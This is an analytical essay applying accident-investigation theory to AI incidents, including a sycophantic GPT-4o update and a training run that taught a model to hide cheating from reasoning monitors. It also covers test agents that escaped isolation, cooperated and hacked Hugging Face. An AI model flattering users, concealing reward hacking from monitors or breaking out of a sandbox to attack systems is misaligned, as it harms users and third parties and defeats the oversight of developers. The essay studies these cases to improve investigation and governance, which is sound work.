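In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason sorts unsafe acts by what the person intended. In slips and lapses, an action does not go as planned. A doctor who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5 has made a slip. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when a nurse forgets a dose until it is late. In a mistake, the person carries out the plan but the plan is wrong, as when a doctor adjusts a dose with the wrong formula. Reason's use of the word "mistake" is narrower than Vaughan's when she called the *Challenger* launch a mistake.

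A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure by someone who does not mean to cause harm. If the person also intends the harm, the act is sabotage.

This classification does not depend on the size of the harm. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales tried to take a double-decker under a low railway bridge, on a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and six people died. Reason treats this as a slip of habit, like taking out one's wallet at a library turnstile. In 1978, however, the English judge Lord Denning ruled that in some jobs a single failure to meet a high standard is enough to justify dismissal. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, replied that everyone makes errors, so under this rule every pilot and control room operator would eventually lose their job.

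### Reason's decision tree

Companies learn about many dangers only if staff report their own errors, and people who expect punishment tend to keep quiet. But Reason opposed a complete amnesty. Workers usually know which colleagues habitually break rules, and are the people most likely to get hurt as a result. He wanted a "just culture", in which people trust that they can report an error and also know where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

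To draw the line, he devised a decision tree, which investigators apply separately to each unsafe act that contributed to an accident.

| What the investigator asks | What follows from the answer |
|---|---|
| Did the person intend both the action and the harm? | If so, it is sabotage or something similar, and probably a matter for the courts |
| Had the person taken alcohol or an unauthorized drug? | If so, the person is highly culpable, though less so if the drug was for a medical condition |
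| Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? | If the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct, the violation may be reckless. If not, it is "system-induced" |
| Would a comparable person have done the same? | If so, the error is blameless, though a person with a history of unsafe acts may need training or counselling |
| If not, was the person badly trained, badly selected or inexperienced? | If so, the error is system-induced and largely blameless. If not, it may be negligent |

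The question about a comparable person is called the substitution test, which Neil Johnston, an airline training captain, proposed. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone of similar qualifications and experience, and asks whether the replacement would have acted differently, given how events looked at the time. Alternatively, the investigator can ask colleagues whether they are sure they would not have done the same.

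*Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) shows why breaking a rule is not enough to establish misconduct. Reason builds on an example from the safety consultant David Marx, in which a technician inspecting an aircraft at night misses a crack in its fuselage. If the technician used a work stand and bright lights, as the airline required, he was unlucky. If he walked underneath with a flashlight to save himself effort, he took an unjustified risk. If he used the flashlight because the stand was broken, there were no strong lights and the plane was about to leave, he still broke the rule, but Reason would hold the company responsible because it had not given him the equipment to follow it.

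Organizational causes reduce a person's culpability, but they don't excuse every unsafe act. The technician whose faulty wiring led to the 1988 Clapham Junction rail disaster in London fails the substitution test, because a properly trained colleague would have done the job differently. Reason still considers him largely blameless, because he was mostly self-taught and nobody had supervised him adequately. The same poor training would not excuse a saboteur at the railway.

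Reason thought that perhaps 90 percent or more of unsafe acts were blameless. His foreword to GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from an international aviation safety network, describes about 10 percent of unsafe acts as culpable. Both figures are impressions from experience, and the share depends on which acts a company counts as culpable.

The substitution test works poorly where a bad practice is common. If everyone at a workplace follows the practice, a colleague would have done the same, so everyone passes. At Walkerton, where the staff had falsified records for decades, the result would depend on whether the imagined replacement came from the same waterworks or a better one. Courts avoid this problem in negligence cases by asking what a reasonable and prudent person would have done, which may be better than what anyone at the workplace did. Reason and his colleague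 Alan Hobbs later added a foresight test, which GAIN describes. The investigator asks whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognize as making a dangerous error more likely, such as working while exhausted from a double shift.

Companies still use versions of these tests. Network Rail's *A guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart* takes investigators through tests of deliberate harm, foresight, substitution and personal history. Hydro Tasmania's *Guide to Fair Play* (2026) keeps Reason's category of system-induced violation.

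Protecting staff from punishment may lead them to report more incidents. British Airways told its crews that it would not normally discipline anyone for reporting an incident, and reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. But more reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Reason cites a Swedish workplace study in which a reporting scheme brought in more suggestions from staff but did not significantly reduce the accident rate. After the staff were trained to recognize incidents, injuries became 56 percent less severe but no less frequent.

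### Judging an executive

An investigator can in principle apply Reason's tree to a finance director as well as to a technician, but managers mostly use such charts to judge the people below them. One question in a chart used at EPUT, an NHS trust in Essex, is whether more senior staff failed to provide the usual supervision. If so, this counts in the junior employee's favour, but the chart, as excerpted, includes no corresponding verdict on the senior staff.

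The psychologist Patrick Hudson developed a version for Shell that does include supervisors and managers. When a violation has become routine, everyone at every level who condoned it gets coaching. But the consequences are still uneven. A worker who breaks a rule for personal benefit gets a warning letter, while managers and supervisors get coaching on setting standards.

An executive who cuts a maintenance budget before an accident certainly intends the cut and almost certainly does not intend the accident, so Reason's question about intention rules out sabotage and little else. His question about procedures is also unlikely to help. Mechanics have manuals, but few companies have a written procedure for how much to spend on maintenance, and executives can often change the rules that do exist. The substitution test can be applied, but it is lenient, since executives at competing companies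 face similar pressure from shareholders and may have made the same cut.

The foresight test is more useful, because an investigator can often establish what an executive had been told. Reason gives the example of Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995. Shortly before, managers in London noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in their Singapore office's dealings. The group treasurer later said there was no excuse for not making this the highest priority, "but there was always something else more pressing". He was negligent even if he broke no written rule, because he knew about the gap and an average treasurer would have recognized the danger.

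But taking a known risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable. Reason quotes a criminal law textbook's example of a surgeon who knows that a patient may die. According to the textbook, whether the risk was justifiable depends on how likely the harm was and how valuable the operation was. Judging an executive therefore requires a view of how much a company should spend on safety, and the executive's peers are not obviously the right people to decide that.

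### The same pressures, different acts

In 1999 Vaughan compared research on mistake, misconduct and disaster, and argued that organizations systematically produce all three in similar ways. Competition, scarce resources, the division of labour and shared beliefs influence what people notice and which choices seem reasonable to them. But she defined each outcome separately. A mistake is a harmful departure from what people intended or expected. Misconduct serves the goals of a person or organization by breaching a law, rule or duty. A disaster differs in the scale of its harm, and can result from either a mistake or misconduct.

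A mistake and an act of misconduct can share an organizational cause and still be different kinds of act. Understaffing can contribute to both a forgotten check and a false certificate, and hiring more people may prevent both. But understaffing does not change the fact that the inspector who signed the false certificate also deceived someone.

*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) had already questioned whether punishment does much to prevent organizational misconduct. Regulators who rely on punishment usually assume that managers are "amoral calculators" who break the law when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Vaughan objected that people do not weigh a penalty if they think they are conforming. The division of labour can even hide an offence from the people committing it, when each does one legitimate part.

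The research she reviewed gave only weak support to the idea that managers calculate whether misconduct is worthwhile. In 17 case studies of misconduct by public bodies, the criminologist Peter Grabosky found careful weighing of costs and benefits in just two. Another study followed white-collar offenders for more than ten years and found that prison had not deterred them from offending again. However, surveys that gave managers hypothetical cases found some deterrent effect in certain situations.

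Her main case, *Challenger*, is limited evidence about punishment because, by her own account, nobody at NASA broke the rules on launch decisions. Another of her examples partly counts against her. Executives who fixed prices in the American electrical equipment industry were following industry custom, which fits her theory, but they also knew that price-fixing was illegal. Someone who knows that can still worry about getting caught, however normal the practice seems. The study of prison covers only people who had already offended, so it cannot show how many others the threat of prison had stopped.

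Vaughan considered punishment appropriate for holding people to account and compensating victims. Her stronger argument, which she made about NASA, is that a guilty manager's successor will face the same pressures. A fine can even increase those pressures by taking money from an organization already short of it. She wanted regulators to visit more often and to make senior managers match their goals to their resources.

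### What the bankers knew

Perrow came to think that such explanations could excuse people who did not deserve it. Two chapters of a book on the financial crisis applied his normal accident theory to it. *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown* (2010) treats finance as a complex and tightly coupled system, in which unusually high mortgage defaults were the component failure. *The Global Crisis of 2007–2009* (2010) also calls the crisis a normal accident, but one that political, regulatory and organizational decisions had made possible.

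In his own chapter, *The meltdown was not an accident*, Perrow (2010) agreed that finance was complex and tightly coupled but denied that this had caused the crisis. He blamed powerful people who knew the risks to their firms, clients and the public. He also rejected the cultural explanation that financial leaders were misled by the ideologies and norms of their time. He argued that they had promoted those ideologies and changed the institutions to serve personal ends. Complexity and coupling, he wrote, "only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive".

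Perrow's evidence included a decade of deregulation and many warnings, and he described it as anecdotal. The existence of a warning does not show that a particular banker believed it, and the warnings that proved right stand out in hindsight. NASA's managers also knew that their O-rings were eroding, and they formally accepted the risk. To show misconduct, Perrow needed evidence that bankers had deceived people or knowingly exposed others to an unjustifiable risk for their own gain. He alleged this, but someone would have to prove it for each banker.

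His conclusion is also more compatible with organizational causes than the title suggests. If complexity and coupling made the damage more extensive, they were contributing factors regardless of what the bankers knew. Prosecutors can pursue a fraud while regulators loosen the connections that let its effects spread.

### Investigators and courts

Dekker argues in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?* that no organization can do both at once, because fear keeps people from sharing what they know. His example is the 1996 crash of ValuJet Flight 592 near Miami, which killed 110 people after oxygen generators in the plane's hold caught fire. Mechanics at SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had not fitted safety caps to the generators, and prosecutors brought charges. Dekker points out that the hangar had no caps. The work card also required mechanics, many of them Spanish speakers, to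 distinguish "expired" generators from "expended" ones.

This explains the missing caps well, but it explains less well why mechanics signed off the work as complete. A company that ignored false signatures would soon be unable to trust any of its records. Dekker is right that the threat of prosecution discourages candour, but that doesn't mean nobody should ever be prosecuted.

Aviation deals with this conflict by giving the two jobs to different institutions. Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, maintained by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, the sole objective of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Any legal proceedings should be separate. The annex also restricts the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements for other uses, unless a competent authority decides that the benefits outweigh the likely harm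 to future investigations.

This separation lets investigators report a weak link between a budget and an accident without convicting anyone on that evidence. It only partly protects witnesses' candour, because courts can question them too. A mechanic who fears prosecution may consult a lawyer before talking to an investigator.

Courts also struggle with organizational causes, as the *Herald of Free Enterprise* case showed. After an inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing, prosecutors charged the ferry company and seven individuals, from the assistant bosun up to directors, with manslaughter. In October 1990 the judge directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants. Under English law at the time, a company was guilty of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was personally guilty, so the prosecution could not combine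 several managers' failings to convict the company. Sheen had found sloppiness at every level, and because the fault was shared among so many people, a conviction was harder to obtain.

The rule favoured large companies, in which several people share decisions that the owner of a small firm makes alone. Parliament replaced it with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. An organization is now guilty if the way it manages or organizes its activities causes a death and grossly breaches its duty of care, meaning that its conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. The way senior management ran those activities must also have been a substantial element in the breach. Senior managers are those who play significant roles in deciding how to run, or in running, all or a substantial part of the organization's activities.

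Prosecutors therefore no longer need to find one guilty director. Jurors may also consider whether attitudes, policies or accepted practices in the organization encouraged or tolerated breaches of safety law. Under the substitution test, a worker can point out in their defense that everyone took the same shortcut, but a jury can count that fact against the company.

The requirement about senior management leaves part of the old problem in place, because a company can still argue that a local manager made the fatal decisions. The first company convicted under the act, in 2011, was Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, an eight-employee firm of the kind that prosecutors could already prosecute under the old rule. The act punishes only organizations, mainly with fines, so individual managers can be prosecuted only under other laws, such as ordinary manslaughter.

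### Accidents and attacks

A company can be guilty under the 2007 act even if nobody in it meant any harm. Some engineers separate loss from intent further and analyse accidents and deliberate attacks with the same method. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) argue that safety and security specialists share the task of preventing losses. Security analysts usually start from threats, such as hackers or spies, but Young and Leveson start from the structure that allowed the system to become vulnerable to them.

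For the English chemical reactor, an analyst using STPA would ask what could lead the computer to let in catalyst without enough cooling water. One possible cause is a false signal, from either a faulty sensor or an intruder. A device that physically stops the catalyst when the water is low would protect the plant against both, and the engineers could install it without knowing which was more likely.

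The main gain from leaving out intent is that investigators can fix a weakness without first settling anyone's motives. They are also less likely to end the inquiry when they find a malicious person to blame, as they once did with careless operators. In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Leveson (2020) defends on practical grounds a definition that combines the two fields. She argues that people can define safety however they like, so the question is which definition leads to the best solutions.

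Intent still matters because an attacker does not behave like a fault. Several independent barriers will rarely fail at once by chance, but an attacker who understands them can defeat them on purpose, and can try something else if one of them holds. Stuxnet, a computer program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, changed their speeds and hid this by showing operators normal readings, which random faults rarely do. *SAFE and Secure* describes a later method that treats safety and security together but explicitly includes a model of the adversary. Analysts can then work out the effects of an error separately from its cause, while still considering that an attacker may have caused it.

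A manager who does not know about a danger will probably welcome better information, while one who is hiding it may falsify the new reports as well. Training and clearer displays are good remedies for ignorance. A company or regulator dealing with concealment needs measurements that the manager cannot alter, surprise inspections, and penalties for lying.

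## Organizational causes in AI accidents

Investigators of AI accidents may be tempted to stop at the model's behaviour, an option Turner and Reason didn't have. Engineers train a language model by repeatedly adjusting it toward answers that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the result can surprise them. An analysis can therefore end with the model's behaviour, with the training and testing that produced or missed it, or with the company that chose the training, the tests and the release date. AI companies have described three cases in enough detail to try tracing the causes back to the company's decisions, although only the last involved a clear loss to someone outside the company.

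### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and on 28 April it began restoring the earlier version.

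OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the training changed. During training, the model writes answers, several "reward signals" rate them, and higher-rated answers become more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

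OpenAI then had several chances to notice the model's flattery before launch. Its automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said it felt slightly off. No launch test measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI followed the test results over the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

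The case fits the five elements of Reason's model fairly easily.

| Element | The GPT-4o update |
|---|---|
| Decision makers | Launched because users in the trial liked the model, despite the testers' doubts |
| Line management | Ran a review that did not formally treat a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch |
| Preconditions | Several training changes combined in one update; testers whose instructions did not mention flattery |
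| Productive activities | Training the update with the new signal and releasing it |
| Defences | Automated tests too narrow to catch flattery, and a user trial that measured approval |

The last row shows the same kind of mistake as the calculation with four barriers. OpenAI's user trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had partly trained the model to earn those same ratings. A model that had learned to please people would tend to do well on that measure, so the trials shared the training's main weakness and were a less independent check than they appeared to be.

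The testers had noticed something, and the final human act that led to the harm was a management decision, not a front-line error.

The organizational cause is unusually easy to establish. If OpenAI had held back the update, nobody outside the trial would have used the flattering model, so the decision to launch passes the "but for" test. The technical cause is less certain, because OpenAI said only that the changes may have contributed in combination. It is also less certain that the lack of a test for flattery was a cause. OpenAI already tested for problems such as deception, but had used those tests more to track progress than to block launches, so a poor result on a flattery test might not have stopped this one.

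In hindsight, the testers look wiser than they could have seemed at the time. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, called the review fairly extensive and noted that odd models are common and that it is hard to say what makes them odd. To judge the decision to launch, one would want to know how often testers had felt uneasy about a model that then caused no trouble. OpenAI doesn't give that figure. It also doesn't mention a deadline or a competitor, so its account can't show whether either influenced the launch.

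OpenAI extended its own analysis of the causes within a week. The fixes in its first post included better training techniques, new instructions to the model and more guardrails. Its second post also covered the launch process. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let behaviour problems block a launch, including on the basis of testers' judgement when the user trial looked good.

### A penalty in the wrong place

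Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies monitor it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any model in production, so Google found this hazard before it caused a loss.

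Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cheats that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

If the signs in the solutions track the true amount of cheating, then for every 1,000 cheats at the start there would have been 1,260 by the end. The number the model did not mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. Anyone who judged the model by what it wrote in its reasoning would have thought it was improving. In Leveson's terms, the penalty damaged the feedback that the company needed to control the model.

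In a comparable run after Google had stopped making the model's thoughts visible, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. Accident investigators rarely get this kind of evidence. They could not repeat the *Herald of Free Enterprise*'s voyage from Zeebrugge with a light on the bridge, but an AI company can often repeat a training run without the suspected cause.

The comparison explains what the penalty did to the model, but not how the penalty came to be used in training. The danger was already known. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites research by Baker and colleagues showing that a model penalized for reasoning about cheating can learn to hide it. For this reason, Google's practice was to leave the reasoning alone. Ontario also had guidelines on chlorine monitors, but nobody checked which wells needed them. An investigator looking for organizational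 causes would therefore ask who had to check that each training run followed Google's practice, how long this run went on before anyone noticed the mistake, and whether the same mistake had affected other runs.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers. The agents left the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

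OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the agents' behaviour partly to training and testing. Training had reinforced some attempts to cheat. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved, and the agents rarely gave up on a task that seemed impossible. OpenAI thinks these unsolved tasks contributed substantially to the incident.

OpenAI also chose to run the tests without many of the safeguards it gives customers, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. This raised the risk of attacks. When OpenAI later repeated such tests with ChatGPT's software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack computer systems fell in some cases by more than a hundredfold. The company also had monitors that read models' reasoning, which it used on many training runs but not on these tests. That omission is harder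 to justify, because a monitor can raise an alarm without interfering with the measurement of a model's ability.

The warnings had begun weeks earlier, as the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August makes clear.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this activity was |
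| 27 June | A security alert led responders to misbehaving agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff shut down the service, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
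| 19–20 July | Another alert led responders to the agents, and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI took about a week to learn that its own agents were responsible. The alert came from activity inside OpenAI's network that was not part of the attack.

Stopping the test on 27 June might not have been enough. OpenAI halted such tests a week later, and the agents got out again within about a day of the restart, so the decision to restart matters more. The people who approved it had repaired the faults they knew about, but the leaders of the response had not understood that the agents were working together. This closely resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy, since one team had seen part of the problem in May and another team needed to know about it in July.

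OpenAI's technical report describes a missed opportunity when it states that some of these signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its shorter post uses "should have", which comes closer to admitting a failure. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than either, because an earlier response might not have prevented the break-in.

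### What the investigators examined

OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They received more than a thousand transcripts and took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the broad terms of the work. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

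The bigger limitation was the scope. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR's team reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, as well as OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. The outsiders could therefore explain in detail why agents joined the attack, but not why staff had let a test continue on 27 June. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the incident.

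OpenAI's technical report covers the decision of 27 June in one sentence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contained no reasoning by OpenAI's employees. An analyst using CAST would have asked what the on-call staff believed, what they had been told to look for, and what consequences they would have faced for stopping the test. Without the answers, a reader can't tell whether the staff were careless or almost anyone in their position would have done the same. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it had responded to the early signs.

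In September the *New York Times* published evidence about OpenAI's top executives. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the article. Months before the incident, two employees had emailed the executives, worried that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The newspaper had seen messages, but the claim that no further security measures followed came from the workers, whom it did not name.

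A missing monitor that nobody has thought about is a latent condition. If the article is right that executives knew about the gap and left it open to meet a release date, they instead took a known risk, and an investigator would have to ask whether it was justifiable. The emails predate the break-in, so hindsight did not shape them. But the article's opening doesn't show how specific the warning was, or whether the executives had reasons to think the existing protections were enough.

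Afterwards, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its tests and required monitoring of the reasoning in all training and tests where its more capable models use tools. It also began writing clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

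The 30-minute rule is the most interesting of these changes because it reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the test continued because nobody had established that it needed to stop, much as *Challenger*'s engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but this estimate benefits from hindsight because the company refined its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and there had already been an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

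### Proposals for routine investigation

Ezell and colleagues want investigators to sort the causes of an agent's accident into three groups. System factors, such as training data and reward signals, come from development. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools, and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides, or acts. The framework is most useful for identifying which records a company should keep, including logs of the agent's activity and reasoning, documentation of the system, and details of the agent's tools. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack these records.

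Ezell and colleagues' framework borrows from HFACS but has no level for organizational influences. They use the GPT-4o update as an example of a system factor and discuss the changes in training. An investigator using their categories would record the new reward signal but would have no obvious place to record the decision to overrule the testers. To explain that decision, a company would also have to keep the testers' comments, the minutes of the launch meeting and the reasons for approval.

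GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, focuses on what the law should require. California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make companies routinely share what they learn. GovAI wants companies to report near misses as well as accidents, including those during training, testing and internal use. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to report what its staff saw in May.

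GovAI also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data companies must preserve, more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action, and follow-up to check that companies carry out the remedies. It suggests trying legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Reason's work on just culture supports this idea, but an employee may fear the company more than the regulator, so protecting only the company would do little for someone who wants to report that executives ignored a warning.

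METR has proposed routine tracking of incidents and independent investigations of their root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would ideally remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. Such experiments can settle the kind of questions about training that investigators in other industries could only argue about, but they can't show what would have happened if a manager had decided differently.

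Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for aviation-style investigation. Aviation investigators have legal powers and choose how far back to look, whereas METR's team came by invitation and worked within dates that OpenAI had set. The team knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. It acknowledged that this had affected some of its judgement calls, but stood by its conclusions. A permanent body with a right of access would not depend on invitations and so would avoid this pressure.

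### Are AI companies normalizing deviance?

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that such incidents belong to a larger pattern. They take four mechanisms of drift from the research on earlier disasters and find all of them in AI companies:

- Production pressure: competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle, so people who urge caution have to prove their case.
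- False assurance from success: each model that a company releases without a catastrophe makes it easier to release the next.
- Structural secrecy: safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases.
- Erosion of independent oversight: companies write, run and enforce most of their own safety tests.

The most important claim here is that a company can complete every safety process and still drift toward disaster. The GPT-4o update gives this some support, because it went through OpenAI's review but the review was inadequate.

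The historical evidence is weaker. Barkett and colleagues rely on three disasters: *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software responded to faulty sensor data. They say they chose these cases for their thorough records, and that the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they lead to failure. But like Turner's cases, theirs include no companies that avoided disaster, so we can infer little about an AI company's chances of disaster from finding the same mechanisms there.

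The three cases do not all clearly show normalization. According to the paper, Boeing engineers expanded the software's authority during development, before a run of safe flights could have reassured them. The case is better evidence of commercial pressure and weak oversight. Vaughan's account of NASA and *Challenger* also includes all four mechanisms, which contradicts Barkett and colleagues' suggestion that they appeared one at a time in the past and appear together only in AI.

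The authors acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun" showing that AI companies are normalizing deviance. Researchers resign in protest and companies revise their safety policies, but both would also happen in companies that were learning under difficult conditions. The authors propose coding the policy revisions by whether they follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or loosen rules after competitors' moves, which would suggest normalization of deviance. The test is sensible but hard to run in such a fast-moving industry. If some rival releases an important model every three weeks, every revision will come within three weeks of a rival's release, whatever prompted it.

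They would also compare the testimony of former employees. Several independent accounts of the same eroding standard would be useful, but people who leave in protest are more likely to have seen something wrong than those who stay. A published policy can remain strict while staff make more and more exceptions to it.

Vaughan could trace NASA's exceptions because she had the engineering reviews for every launch. A comparable study of AI companies would need a dated list of the anomalies each company's staff found, showing who learned of each one, how they classified it and why they let the work continue. The study would also have to include cases where staff stopped a test or a launch, and companies that had no serious accident.

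The most useful OpenAI records would be those behind the decision of 27 June. If staff had once stopped tests when agents broke out of bounds, then gradually let such tests continue because nothing bad had happened, that would be normalization of deviance. OpenAI describes cheating by models as a common problem in training, so its staff may well have grown used to it. But if the on-call staff had never heard of the sighting in May, structural secrecy would explain more. Or they may simply have misjudged a new kind of event, in which case the company needed better training and clearer rules for stopping a test.

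## Whether the precedent supports a wider meaning of AI alignment

Any explanation of why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June will have to be about people, but some authors would still call such a decision a failure of AI alignment. Alignment, in its usual narrow sense, means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend for it. These authors want the term to also cover developer conduct, such as an AI company's incentives, release decisions, oversight and candour. Safety science looks like a precedent because its investigators moved from studying the person at the controls to studying the organization behind that person. Even if that shift is a good reason to investigate AI companies, it may not justify changing what "alignment" means.

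### Why include the developer?

A detailed argument for a wider meaning comes from LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. He starts from what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a shareholder, delegates work to an agent, such as a manager, who may have other aims or know things the principal does not. LaCroix treats the AI system as the agent and describes three sources of misalignment:

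- Objectives: the measure that developers train the system on is only a stand-in for what they want.
- Information: people cannot observe or check what the system is doing.
- Principals: people want different things from the system, and it serves some of them at the expense of others.

LaCroix's main example is software that predicts where crime will happen. Developers cannot train it on future crimes, so they use past arrests. Arrests partly reflect where the police have patrolled, so the software sends more officers to neighbourhoods that already had many, and those officers make more arrests. The residents have the least chance of inspecting or correcting the system. LaCroix concludes that a system can be well aligned with a company's goals yet badly misaligned with the public's. He therefore sees alignment mainly as a question of governance: who sets the objectives, who can inspect the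 system and who can challenge its use.

Others have reached similar positions. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) describes alignment as a problem for organizations and nations as well as individuals. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose aligning AI and institutions together. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) explains that, on their view, the AI system, the organization that operates it and the wider society must all be aligned, because a model can behave as intended and still do harm as part of an exploitative business. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls the goals of AI companies misaligned with those of the communities they push aside.

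The history of accident analysis seems to support a wider meaning of AI alignment. An investigator who concludes only that a model was misaligned resembles one who concluded only that a pilot had erred. Stopping at the model is arguably even worse, because a developer chooses the model's training data, reward signals, tests and release date, while pilots bring aims and habits that the airline did not create. Training can also leave a model with goals that nobody chose, but the developer still decided how to train it and whether to release it.

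The 2018 Uber crash shows that an investigator who examines only the machine can miss organizational causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, recount that commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They had done so for reasons that a better vision system would not have removed. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

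Supporters of a wider meaning also worry about where money and attention go. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes Dai's complaint that alignment work at companies "often turns into product development in disguise" and cites Gebru and Torres, who think the technical focus helps developers evade accountability. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that companies may have an economic reason not to study or publicize the harms of products they have already released. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the International AI Safety Report, argues that a purely technical definition of an AI system excludes remedies such as working procedures, user training requirements, and bans.

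These incentives are real, but they would remain if the definition changed. A company that did not want to examine its own conduct could hold a staff training day and count it as alignment work. Showing that the narrow meaning causes the neglect would require evidence that terminology shapes funding, and it may well be that funding shapes terminology.

### What safety researchers renamed

Safety researchers widened the term "safety" and lengthened the list of accident causes, but they did not rename the faults. An analyst can trace part of the Three Mile Island accident to a memo that stalled at Babcock & Wilcox and still say that a valve stuck open. Calling both "valve failure" would help neither the mechanic, who needs to know about the valve, nor the regulator, who needs to know about the memo.

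*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to AI. The title adapts Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a 1965 book about cars, and "AUC" is a common score for a model's accuracy. In Nader's day the car industry promoted safety through "Engineering, Education, and Enforcement", with engineering meaning the design of roads rather than cars. Nader argued that safety also depended on how manufacturers designed cars, including how the design affected occupants in the "second collision", when they hit the inside of the vehicle.

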